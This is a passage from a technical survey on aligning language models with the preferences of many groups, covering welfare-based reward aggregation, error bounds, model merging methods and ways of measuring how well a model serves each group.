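Researchers call the last two steps pessimistic optimization. Suppose one policy has an estimated value of 0.60 for each of two groups, but the small group has compared few answers like the ones that policy gives, so the lowest plausible values are 0.58 for the large group and 0.30 for the small one. A second policy has estimated values of 0.55 and 0.50, with minimums of 0.53 and 0.45. With equal weights, the first policy has the higher estimated Nash welfare (0.60 versus 0.52), but pessimistic optimization chooses the second because its Nash welfare is higher when calculated from the minimums (0.49 versus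 0.42).

This protects a small group from a developer's lucky guesses, but an answer that would suit the group very well can lose because its members have not compared enough similar answers.

### The error bound

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac1n\left(k^2+\frac{d\,k^2\log d}{G}+\log\frac{G}{\delta}\right)}.$$

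- $n$ is the number of comparisons from each group, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. If groups supply different numbers, $n$ is the smallest group's number.
- $k^2$ is the cost of estimating a group's own weights. Data from other groups cannot reduce it.
- $d\,k^2\log d/G$ is the cost of finding the traits, which the $G$ groups share.
- $\log(G/\delta)$ is the cost of needing every group's confidence set to be right at once. It grows very slowly.
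- $C$ measures coverage, meaning how well each group's comparisons vary in the features that matter for the best policy. It takes the value for the worst-covered group. If a group's answer pairs differ only a tenth as much in the one feature that matters, $C$ is 10 times as large, and the group needs 100 times as many comparisons.

For a group learned alone, the corresponding bound has roughly $d+\log(G/\delta)$ inside the brackets. The number of comparisons each group needs is proportional to the bracketed term, so we can compare the two methods by comparing these terms. The table assumes 1,000 features, three traits and 95% confidence, and ignores the constants, which may differ between the methods.

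| Groups | Bracket, learned jointly | Bracket, learned separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,231 | 1,005 |
| 100 | 638 | 1,008 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 1,012 |

With 1,000 groups, joint learning needs about a twelfth as many comparisons from each group as separate learning does. The bounds for the two methods are equal at about 63 groups, or roughly $k^2\log d$, and with 10 groups the bound for joint learning is worse. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a developer with a handful of demographic groups.

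The guarantee would be most useful to a developer who treats each user as a group, but it is weakest in that case because it requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$. In this example, each user would have to supply well over 1,000 comparisons, whereas the PRISM dataset has at most 50 per person.

Zhong and colleagues also proved that for some problems of this kind, every method has a worst-case error of at least a constant times $C\sqrt{k/n}$, however many other groups there are. Even a better method would therefore need data from the group itself. There is a gap of $\sqrt{k}$ between this limit and the best guarantee for their method, and closing it is an open problem in statistics.

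### The same rate for three rules

The bound has the same form for the utilitarian sum, Nash welfare and maximin. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice among them mainly determines the social goal, not how hard the rewards are to learn.

As data accumulate, errors shrink at the same rate under different welfare functions, but the constant factor in the error bound can differ a lot. Nash welfare magnifies errors in a badly served group's value, especially when the constant that keeps all rewards positive is small.

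The guarantees depend on several other assumptions:

- Every comparison carries the correct group label, and each group's tastes stay the same.
- People answer honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that they can gain by misreporting under the pessimistic version of the sum.
- The model always gives the same answer to a prompt. The bound compares it with the best policy of this kind, so a fair lottery might do better under maximin or Nash welfare.
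- Someone has fixed the zero point of the rewards in advance.
- The groups' tastes vary enough to reveal all $k$ traits.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 24 groups, 24 features and three traits. The groups formed three camps with different favorite answers, and another answer was a compromise. Joint learning came closer to the highest Nash welfare than separate learning did at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per group. This result doesn't follow from the formula, whose bracketed term is about 44 for joint learning and 30 for separate learning, so the bound is probably too loose when there are few groups. Some of the advantage may also come from pessimism, which the separate method didn't use.

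Two pooled reward models kept a substantial gap no matter how much data they were trained on. One of them gave every group equal total weight, so the gap came from the missing labels rather than from unequal numbers of comparisons.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* proves a similar bound for training a separate model for each person, without requiring the traits to be weighted sums of features. It also covers new users, whose comparisons only have to determine their own $k$ weights once the traits have been learned from other people's data.

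No reward function can represent the preferences of a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For such preferences, Zhong and colleagues average the groups' head-to-head margins and look for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats. Their guarantee is very weak in practice. With 10 groups, 100 prompts and 10 answers to each prompt, it would take over 160 million comparisons per group to ensure that no other lottery beats the chosen one by more than 0.1.

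### Learning from experience instead of a fixed dataset

Mandal and Gan, whose axioms single out Nash welfare, studied a system that is given the rewards of $G$ agents but must learn the effects of its actions. It acts over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Its regret is the total welfare lost over all episodes compared with always following the best policy. The table lists their regret bounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

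| Objective | Regret of their algorithm, at most | Regret of any algorithm in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | $G\,H^{G+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ | $G\,(H/2)^G\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Maximin | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Generalized Gini | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |

Generalized Gini welfare includes the plain average as a special case, so the last row also covers the utilitarian sum with equal weights. All the bounds grow with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. If agents care only about their totals over all episodes, and can therefore take turns, another algorithm lowers the maximin bound by a factor of $H$.

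Most of the exponential growth in the lower bound for Nash welfare comes from the units in which welfare is measured, so the bound is a weaker argument against Nash welfare than it appears. Mandal and Gan multiply the agents' values without taking a root. Each agent can collect up to $H$ units of reward per episode, so with $H=10$ the product can reach 100,000 for five agents and 10 billion for ten.

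In the example used in the proof, all the agents have the same objective. The best policy gives each agent roughly $(\tfrac12+\Delta)H$, while a policy that misses the right action gives each about $\tfrac12H$. The geometric means differ by about $\Delta H$ regardless of the number of agents, but the gap between the products grows exponentially with that number.

Zhong and colleagues use the geometric mean, which is one reason their bound doesn't become very large. They also study a different problem, learning unknown rewards from a fixed set of comparisons. Each answer ends the interaction, so there are no later consequences to discover. This fits a chatbot trained on recorded preferences, while Mandal and Gan's setting fits an agent that allocates vaccines or hospital beds and sees the results.

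### Shared traits in maximin training

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model separately, so a small group's model is unreliable. *SharedRep-RLHF* (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank, and MaxMin-RLHF brought the two groups close to parity only when the minority's share was at least about 20%.

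Separate reward models waste information because groups that disagree about style may agree about much else, such as whether an answer to a math problem should be correct. The new method gives the reward model a shared layer that is trained on every group's comparisons. Each group's reward is a weighted mixture of the traits in that layer. Training the language model works as in MaxMin-RLHF, except that the theoretical version subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the rewards.

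The paper's bound on the number of comparisons has two parts. The first, as in training on a single reward, grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss in the lowest group value. The second covers the comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group. It grows roughly with $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures how much that group stands out from the rest, so halving $\Delta$ requires about 16 times as many comparisons for this part.

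This result relies on an estimate of reward error that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of how much data each group supplied. That cannot be right for a group with no comparisons, since there would be no data from which to estimate its mixture of traits. Zhong and colleagues' bound, which depends on the smallest group's data, is more believable.

The proof also identifies the worst-off group as the one whose own ideal model is the most random. But adding a constant to all of a group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing that group's ideal model. So the proof needs at least a meaningful zero point for each group's rewards.

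The experiments are better evidence that sharing helps. In one, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, solved school math problems for two simulated groups. Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The rest of the weight went to short answers for the majority and to detailed, Socratic explanations for the minority. The table shows how often each model's answer scored higher under the minority's scoring rule than the answer from a model trained on the groups' true rewards. A rate of 50% would mean the two models did equally well.

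| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's reported gain of up to 20 percentage points comes from the test with a 5% minority. With minorities of 15% and 20%, the shared method did worse than MaxMin-RLHF. A group with enough data may be better off with its own reward model than with traits learned mostly from other people. The results are also erratic. MaxMin-RLHF served a 1% minority better than a 5% one, so a single training run at each share is weak evidence.

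On film reviews, the gain in the minority's win rate ranged from 0.8 to 7.5 points, and on helpful and harmless dialogue it was 1 or 2 points. A developer with a very small group should probably share traits, and one whose smallest group supplies 15% or more of the data should try both methods.

### Whom to ask next

Better statistics can only help a developer learn more from the comparisons it already has. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers how to choose which new ones to collect. An AI model predicts every person's choice in every comparison. The developer can afford to ask people about only some of these choices, and trains on the AI's predictions for the rest.

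They score each person by how accurate that person's training labels are. The score, $U_i$, is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels, and a label that comes from the person has no error. They then apply a power-mean type of welfare function to these scores, with a weight $w_i$ for each person. The value of asking person $i$ one more question is approximately proportional to

$$(\text{expected error removed})\times w_i\times(U_i+0.5)^{\,p-1}.$$

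At $p=1$, only the error and the weight matter. At $p=-5$, a question to someone with a score of 0.7 is worth about 2.5 times as much as an equally informative question to someone with a score of 0.9.

Nobody knows the error before asking, so the method estimates it from the predictions of three other AI models. Suppose the main model gives one answer a 90% chance of being preferred. If the other models' predictions also average 90%, the expected squared error is 0.09. If they average 50%, it is 0.41, which makes the question much more useful. The method picks the most valuable question, updates that person's score and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure maximizes the estimated welfare for a given number of questions.

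The method was tested on simulated people with artificial preferences from four regions, with 20% of the true labels revealed. One setting used $p=-5$ and gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the people. A language model trained on the resulting data recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. The best alternative, which looks for disagreement between AI models and for varied prompts, recovered 50% to 59%. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the method led that alternative by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average, and by 0.7 to 1.3 points for the tenth of people whom each model predicted worst.

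The welfare function clearly affected who received accurate labels, but most of this effect disappeared after training. With $p=1$, doubling the weight of the chosen tenth raised its label accuracy by 9 to 10 points and gave it more than a third of all questions. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues compared four welfare settings, none of the trained model's accuracy measures varied by more than 0.13 points across settings, while its lead over random questioning was at least 0.37 points. Finding the AI's mistakes mattered more than the exact priorities. Similarly, the choice of welfare function made little difference when Bakker and colleagues ranked draft statements.

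Thirteen people also ranked the trained models' answers by how well they suited the simulated users. The new method had an average rank of 2.30 (1 is best), compared with 2.75 for random questioning and 2.31 for training on all the true labels. Training on all the true labels produced the top-ranked answer more often than the new method did, 38% of the time against 27%.

The method could miss the people it is meant to find if all the AI models misjudge a group in the same way, because their agreement would look like accuracy. For example, if they all give an answer a 90% chance of being preferred when the true chance is 10%, the estimated squared error is 0.09 but the actual one is 0.73. The method would then rarely select that group for questions. A developer should therefore reserve some questions for randomly chosen comparisons in every group and check the models' predictions against the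 answers.

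## Combining rewards before training or merging models afterwards

Most of the methods so far combine the groups' rewards or losses first and then train one model. A developer can instead train a separate model for each group and merge the models afterwards. For the utilitarian sum, both methods produce the same model in theory. In practice they differ in accuracy and in how much compute they need, and merging lets a developer change the groups' weights without training again.

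### Why the order does not matter for a sum

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best model for group $g$ alone, $\pi_g$, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_g/\beta)$. The best model for a weighted sum has the same form, with $\sum_g w_g r_g$ as the reward. Because the weights add up to 1,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_g w_g r_g\Big)=\prod_g\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_g/\beta)\big)^{w_g}\;\propto\;\prod_g \pi_g^{\,w_g}.$$

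The best compromise is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities from the groups' own best models, rescaled to add up to 1. The welfare function here is the sum of the groups' values, not Nash welfare, which is a geometric mean of those values.

Suppose the first group's model gives answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the second group's model gives A 20% and B 80%. Merging the models with equal weights gives A $\sqrt{0.9\times0.2}=0.42$ and B $\sqrt{0.1\times0.8}=0.28$, which rescale to 60% and 40%. Combining the rewards before training gives the same result. If $\beta=1$ and the reference model finds both answers equally likely, the first group's reward is $\ln 9=2.20$ higher for A, and the second group's is $\ln 4=1.39$ higher for B. The averaged reward is therefore 0.41 higher for A, so the trained model gives A with probability $\sigma(0.41)=0.60$.

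The groups' models must share a reference model and a penalty strength $\beta$. If a developer trains one group's model with half the $\beta$ of the others, that group's rewards count double in the merged model.

### Maximin as a search for weights

Like the worst-group loss in group-robust preference optimization, maximin can be rewritten with adjustable weights $\lambda$, as a maximum over models and a minimum over weights. Under some conditions the two can change places:

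$$\max_\pi\min_\lambda\Big[\sum_g\lambda_gV_g(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big]=\min_\lambda\max_\pi\Big[\sum_g\lambda_gV_g(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big].$$

The geometric mean solves the inner problem on the right-hand side, which is a weighted sum. The only remaining step is to find the right weights, one per group.

Exchanging the maximum over models with the minimum over weights relies on Sion's minimax theorem, which requires that whenever two models are available, every random mixture of them is available too. Models that can choose any probabilities meet this condition, but models that must always give the same answer do not. Suppose two groups value answer A at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1), and there is no KL penalty. Any single answer leaves one group with 0, but for every set of weights the better answer has a weighted sum of at least 0.5. Minimizing over weights therefore gives 0.5, but only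 a coin toss between A and C gives both groups an expected value of 0.5. Real networks cannot represent every mixture either, so for them the exchange is an approximation.

*MPO* carries out this search after replacing each group's reward with $\beta\log(\pi_g/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_g$ is the group's own best model. This removes the arbitrary zero point. A group's value minus the KL penalty then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_g)$, so the method minimizes the merged model's largest divergence from any group's own best model. This is a shortfall rule rather than plain maximin. In the example with answers A and B, the weights are 0.48 and 0.52, and the merged model gives A 58% of the time. The units of reward still matter, because doubling a group's rewards moves its own best model further from the reference model.

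The method starts with equal weights. At each step, it samples a prompt and a batch of answers from the reference model, calculates the probability each group's model assigns to those answers, and adjusts the weights. It doesn't train a new language model.

### Approximating the geometric mean

Developers have several ways to build a compromise, and only some of them aim at the geometric mean.

| Route | Training runs | Models run for each answer | What it produces |
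|---|---|---|---|
| Train on combined rewards | One for each set of weights | One | The geometric mean, if training fully succeeds |
| Average the parameters | One per group | One | An approximation that needs similar models |
| Mix the output probabilities | One per group | All of them | The geometric mean of each next token |
| Draw a group's model at random | One per group | One | The ordinary average of the models |

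**Parameter averaging** takes a weighted average of each parameter across the groups' models. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for models trained on different rewards from the same starting point. A language model scores each possible next token, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. Averaging two models' scores therefore gives the geometric mean of their next-token probabilities, after rescaling. Averaging their parameters has nearly the same effect only while both models stay close to their starting point, where scores change roughly in proportion to parameters. In the paper's image-captioning test, averaging predictions worked better than averaging parameters but doubled the computation needed for each caption.

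**Mixing outputs** avoids that approximation but introduces another, because the formula applies to whole answers and a language model writes one token at a time. Suppose two models both start an answer with the token P or Q equally often. After P, they continue in the same way. After Q, there are two possible endings, and each model gives a different one 99% probability and the other 1%. The geometric mean over whole answers starts with P 83% of the time, because every answer that starts with Q is unlikely under one of the models. Mixing token by token starts with P only 50% of the time, because both models give P and Q equal probability as the first token. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), which introduced one such method, MOD, acknowledges that working token by token may make answers worse.

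A random draw does not approximate the geometric mean. Suppose two groups want opposite answers, A and C, and both find B acceptable.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Second group's | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Geometric mean | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Random draw | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |

The geometric mean favors answers to which neither model gives a low probability, so B becomes the most common answer. Under a random draw, B is no more common than before. Halpern and colleagues note that over repeated use such a mixture preserves the population's diversity, which they consider particularly useful for creative work.

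### How well merging works

Rame and colleagues compared parameter averaging with training on combined rewards, using the open model LLaMA-7B to write summaries. One reward model favored completeness and the other factual accuracy. They scored each method by the area between its best trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while training on combined rewards scored 0.340 and 1.186. The results were about equally good, but averaging took two training runs, while training on combined rewards needed a new run for every set of reward weights.

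Completeness and accuracy rarely conflict the way groups of people can. The same paper included a harder case, locating objects in pictures, where training on small objects made the model worse at large ones. Averaging the models for small, medium and large objects equally only restored the original model's performance. Training directly on all three sizes did no better, so the cause was probably the conflict between the goals rather than the averaging.

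*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested model averaging on preferences about writing. The researchers used Tulu-7B and six preferences in three opposed pairs, which the MaxMin-RLHF experiment later reused. Each simulated user had one preference from each pair, for example simple, detailed and friendly answers, so there were eight possible combinations. The researchers trained one model per preference and averaged the three that matched a user's preferences. They mainly compared this with a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences in the prompt.

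GPT-4 preferred the averaged models 53% of the time, while human judges preferred the single model 56% of the time. Jang and colleagues then added two styles, sassy and sarcastic. Averaging required two new training runs, whereas the single model had to be retrained on 16 combinations, and GPT-4 preferred the averaged models 59% of the time. However, the researchers never averaged opposed preferences, such as answers for schoolchildren and answers for PhD students, so their results support combining one user's wishes more than finding a compromise between groups.

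*MPO* tests the worst-off objective more directly, using Qwen 2.5-7B and three goals: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the reference model's. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Parameter averaging, equal weights | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
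| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | Parameter averaging, equal weights | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum under both penalties. With the weaker penalty, it led parameter averaging by only 1.5 points and lost 6.3 points on harmlessness. All three methods made the model less helpful than it was before training. The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because MaxMin-RLHF used reinforcement learning on ready-made reward models, while MPO merged models trained with DPO.

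With the weaker penalty, the search gave the humor model a weight of almost zero. *MPO* explains that the harmlessness model already scored high on humor. The reward model's scores support this, but the harmlessness model's win rate on humor was only 46.3% with GPT judges. How well a search for weights can protect a group is limited by how well the groups' models and rewards reflect what people want.

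In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how closely merging reproduces direct training. They trained six versions of Alpaca-7B, each with a different balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. For balances in between, they either averaged the two nearest models or used the nearest one, and compared the result with a model trained for that exact balance.

| Method | Average gap in helpfulness score | Average gap in harm score |
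|---|---|---|
| Average of the two nearest models | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Nearest model | 1.06 | 2.32 |

Averaging the models came closer overall, but it was far off on helpfulness when the target gave helpfulness 90% of the weight. In five of the ten comparisons, Tsoi and Dönmez could not detect a difference between the averaged model and the directly trained one. They trained each model only once, and merging similar models is easier than merging models for opposed groups.

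How models were trained may also affect how well they merge. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) merged models trained for different tasks. Plain averaging reduced performance by a mean of 22% for models trained on example answers and 17% for models trained with reinforcement learning. With TIES, a merging method that resolves conflicts over whether to raise or lower a parameter, the losses were 19% and 7.1%. *MAPES* (2026) instead weights each model's change to a parameter by how well it matches the direction that would better satisfy the preferences that model was trained on. This could help when a large change in one group's model has little to do with what the group wants.

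### Turning other welfare functions into weighted sums

Searching for weights also works for Nash welfare and the other power means of group values. The search is needed because the right weights are the derivatives of the welfare function at the best model, whose group values aren't known in advance. This approach covers only ex ante welfare. If the welfare function is applied to each answer's rewards instead, there may be no fixed weights that reproduce it.

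*Projection Optimization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, finds the weights step by step as it moves the model toward its target region, where the power mean reaches a chosen level. Each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the current model's values, net of the KL penalty, and find the nearest point in the target region.
2. Use the direction from the current values to that point as the new weights.
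3. Find the best model for the weighted sum with those weights.

Suppose the target is a Nash welfare of 0.5 for two equally weighted groups, and the current values are 0.80 and 0.20, which give 0.40. The nearest point that meets the target is about (0.836, 0.299). Reaching it requires increases of 0.036 and 0.099, so the next weights are about 0.26 and 0.74.

If the target level is too low, the search can stop at a mediocre model. If no model can reach it, the method returns the model closest to the region, which may not have the highest welfare.

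The practical version mixes the outputs of existing models in the third step, so it needs no further training. The experiment used three Llama 2-7B models, one each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, and ran for seven rounds. The table shows the distance from the target region for $p=0.5$; smaller distances are better.

| Goals | Weights | Projection | Output mixing | Parameter averaging | Training on combined reward |
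|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| Harmless, helpful | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
| Harmless, humorous | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.578 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 2.011 |
| Harmless, humorous | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.882 | 1.970 |

Projection did much better on the first pair of goals and about the same as output mixing on the second. Output mixing and parameter averaging kept the listed weights throughout, so projection's advantage comes from adjusting them. Direct training was at a disadvantage because the researchers replaced negative rewards with zero so they could take square roots. A model then gets no signal that it is improving while its rewards are still negative.

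Projection had mixed results against MaxMin-RLHF. On harmlessness and helpfulness, projection had the higher minimum reward, 0.034 compared with −0.135. On harmlessness and humor, MaxMin-RLHF did better, 1.146 compared with 1.097, although the paper describes its own method as better overall. In seven of ten further tests with two groups that had different targets, projection came closer to the targets than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF did.

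### Voting on policies

All of these methods depend on the units of each group's rewards, unlike the policy rankings of Alamdari and colleagues. The researchers describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a solid with flat faces. A group's rating of a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume made up of policies the group likes no better than that one. Multiplying the group's rewards by 10 or adding a constant to them leaves this fraction unchanged.

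Their "max-quantile" rule picks the policy whose lowest rating from any group is highest. Some policy always gets a rating of at least $1/e$, or about 37%, from every group, however many groups there are. The solid's center of mass is one such policy, because any flat cut through it leaves at least that share of the volume on each side. Another rule adds up the ratings, as the Borda rule does with rankings.

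Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who could visit one of five warehouses at a time. Ten simulated people cared about different warehouses, and their reward scales varied at random. Inequality, measured by the Gini index (0 means perfect equality), was 0.06 under max-quantile, 0.10 under Borda, 0.20 under the sum and 0.21 under a leximin version of maximin. The researchers put everyone's rewards on a common scale before measuring inequality, but the sum and leximin had not used that scale, so the test mainly shows how much arbitrary units can distort those two rules.

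The task had only 243 situations and six actions. For a language model, nearly all of the volume would be policies that write gibberish, so every group would rate any fluent model near 100%, and the ratings would barely distinguish one fluent model from another.

### Which route to use

When new groups keep arriving, merging takes less compute than training on combined rewards, which has to start again each time. With merging, a developer trains one model for each new group and keeps the others, though MPO must also search for new weights.

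Parameter averaging is the easiest way to try many group weights, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. Output mixing makes more sense when the groups' models have drifted far apart, but every model must stay in memory and process every token. If the model's exact behavior matters, Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training directly for the group weights once the developer has chosen them.

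Groups that cannot share their comparisons, such as hospitals, can each train a model and share only its parameters for merging. Rame and colleagues point out that this approach suits federated learning. Sharing only parameters doesn't guarantee privacy, since a model can memorize some of its training data. A group with few comparisons may also be unable to train a good model alone.

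## Measuring how well a model serves each group

Researchers measure how well a finished model serves each group in four main ways, whether the developer combined rewards before training or merged models afterwards. They check how accurately a reward model predicts the group's choices, how often a judge imitating the group prefers the model's answers, and how closely the model matches the group's survey answers. They also ask members of the group to rate the model, which is the only one of the four measures in which the people it is supposed to serve judge it themselves.

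### Predicting a group's choices

A reward model's accuracy for a group is the share of the group's recorded comparisons in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. This accuracy takes few resources to measure and shows whether the developer has learned what the group wants, but it doesn't test the language model.

Like the lowest possible loss, the highest possible accuracy differs between groups. If a group splits 60–40 on every pair of answers, no reward model can predict more than 60% of its choices. Real groups are often divided. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers. Within the six gender, political and ethnic groups the study compared, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

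Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a language model arbitrarily slowly if it gives almost equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model with larger gaps can do better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) discusses this "proxy gap" between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained on it. It notes that most benchmarks test reward models in isolation.

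### Judges that imitate a group

Win rates test the language model's own answers. Typically, another AI model reads a description of a person or group and picks the answer that person or group would prefer, as GPT-4 did in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment.

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested whether GPT-4 could use a description of a real person to predict which of two answers that person chose. It was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM and 63.5% on survey questions from OpinionQA, compared with 50% for guessing. On PRISM, it was right about 90% of the time when it reported high certainty, but that covered only 120 of 991 cases.

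People who read the same descriptions did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 OpinionQA cases, they were right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. The descriptions probably contained too little information, a problem that a stronger judge could not fix.

Even random errors by the judge can make a badly served group look better off. Suppose two groups both prefer the new model's answer only 35% of the time. If the judge is right 90% of the time for one group and 65% for the other, the measured win rates are 38% and 45.5%, so the group that the judge understands less seems better served.

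Errors based on stereotypes are worse. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were on a five-point scale. They compared each model's ratings with those of real annotators, both when the prompt named the annotators' group and when it didn't.

Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black annotator made their ratings less like those of Black annotators. Similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. The drop for offensiveness is equivalent to getting another 30% of the ratings wrong by one point. Averaged over all groups, naming the group had almost no effect, because gains for groups such as White annotators and men offset the losses.

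The models also exaggerated or invented differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's offensiveness ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but naming women in the prompt raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but naming the group in the prompt helped them no more than it helped smaller models. The study used short texts rather than pairs of chatbot answers, so the effect on win rates could be larger or smaller.

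Some evidence on automated judges is more favorable. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between human ratings and those of the automated judge in OvertonBench, a test of how well answers represent people's views. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge tracked participants' average rating about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants did. Adding more people improved the estimate much more than running the judge again. But predicting the overall average is easier than predicting how one group differs from it.

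Agreement between AI judges is also weak evidence that they are right. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges given a user profile agreed with people 89.5% of the time on ordinary prompts, but 50% of the time on a small set of prompts rewritten for particular users. The AI judges agreed with each other on every prompt in the small set, though the researchers had chosen those prompts partly for that agreement, while the human judges agreed with each other only 40% of the time.

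Changing the judge's instructions can change what the score means. OvertonBench's judge was originally asked whether a user would feel that the whole answer represented their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the instructions to ask whether an answer with several perspectives included the user's. The paper acknowledges that this measures something different. A user could find their opinion in the answer and still dislike it. Checking the original judge against human ratings doesn't validate the judge with the new instructions.

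A judge that applies one standard to everyone can miss differences in what each group prefers. Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' answers for emotional awareness. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 percentage points higher than models trained on Black participants' ratings. But in the training data, Black participants had rated the same answers 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants had. The groups apparently had different standards, so we can't infer from GPT-4o-mini's scores which model either group would prefer.

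### Matching survey answers

GlobalOpinionQA, the survey data used to test group-robust preference optimization, contains answers from people in different countries, and OpinionQA contains answers from demographic groups in the United States. For each answer, researchers compare the share of a group that chose it with the probability that a model gives it.

Opinion-survey benchmarks test whether a model can predict what a group's members say about themselves and the world. One OpinionQA question, quoted in *SimBench* (2025), is about a household's financial situation, with answers ranging from living comfortably to lacking money for basic expenses. A model could reproduce a group's answers exactly and still give people in that group bad advice about an unpaid bill.

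Even on questions of opinion, a model that matches a group's opinions can satisfy its members less than one that doesn't. Suppose 60% of a group favors answer A and 40% favors C. Everyone values their favorite at 1, the other side's favorite at 0 and a compromise, B, at 0.8. A model that matches the group's first choices gives A 60% of the time and C 40%, for an average satisfaction of $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. Always giving A would yield 0.60, and always giving B would yield 0.80.

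*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) treats matching a population's answers as a separate goal from covering a range of views or adopting a requested one. It also shows that a perfect overall match can hide large errors for each group. In its example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts the overall share, 50%, exactly.

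A high score can also be less impressive than it looks. *Population Fidelity* (2026) points out that predicting the same average answer for every group can already score well. If this baseline scores $S_0$ and the model scores $S$, the paper measures the improvement as

$$\frac{S-S_0}{1-S_0}.$$

A model that scores 0.90 when the baseline scores 0.88 has closed only 17% of the remaining distance to a perfect score.

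### Ratings by members of the group

PRISM and newer datasets contain ratings from the people whose preferences researchers want to know. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, 66% of comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how people disagree about the same answers.

Researchers can use these records to test a reward model or a simulated judge, but they need new ratings to learn what people think of a new model's answers. Petrova and colleagues had participants talk to two models at once for at least three turns and then choose between them, which is closer to normal use than judging a single reply.

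Members' ratings can mislead too. People can use the same rating scale differently, so a higher average rating doesn't prove that one group is better served than another. Asking people to choose between two models avoids this problem, but the model they prefer may still be bad. Short conversations also give people little basis for some judgments. Participants in Petrova and colleagues' study declared a tie 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked for an overall winner. People may also like a false answer if they can't tell it's false.

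### Circular tests

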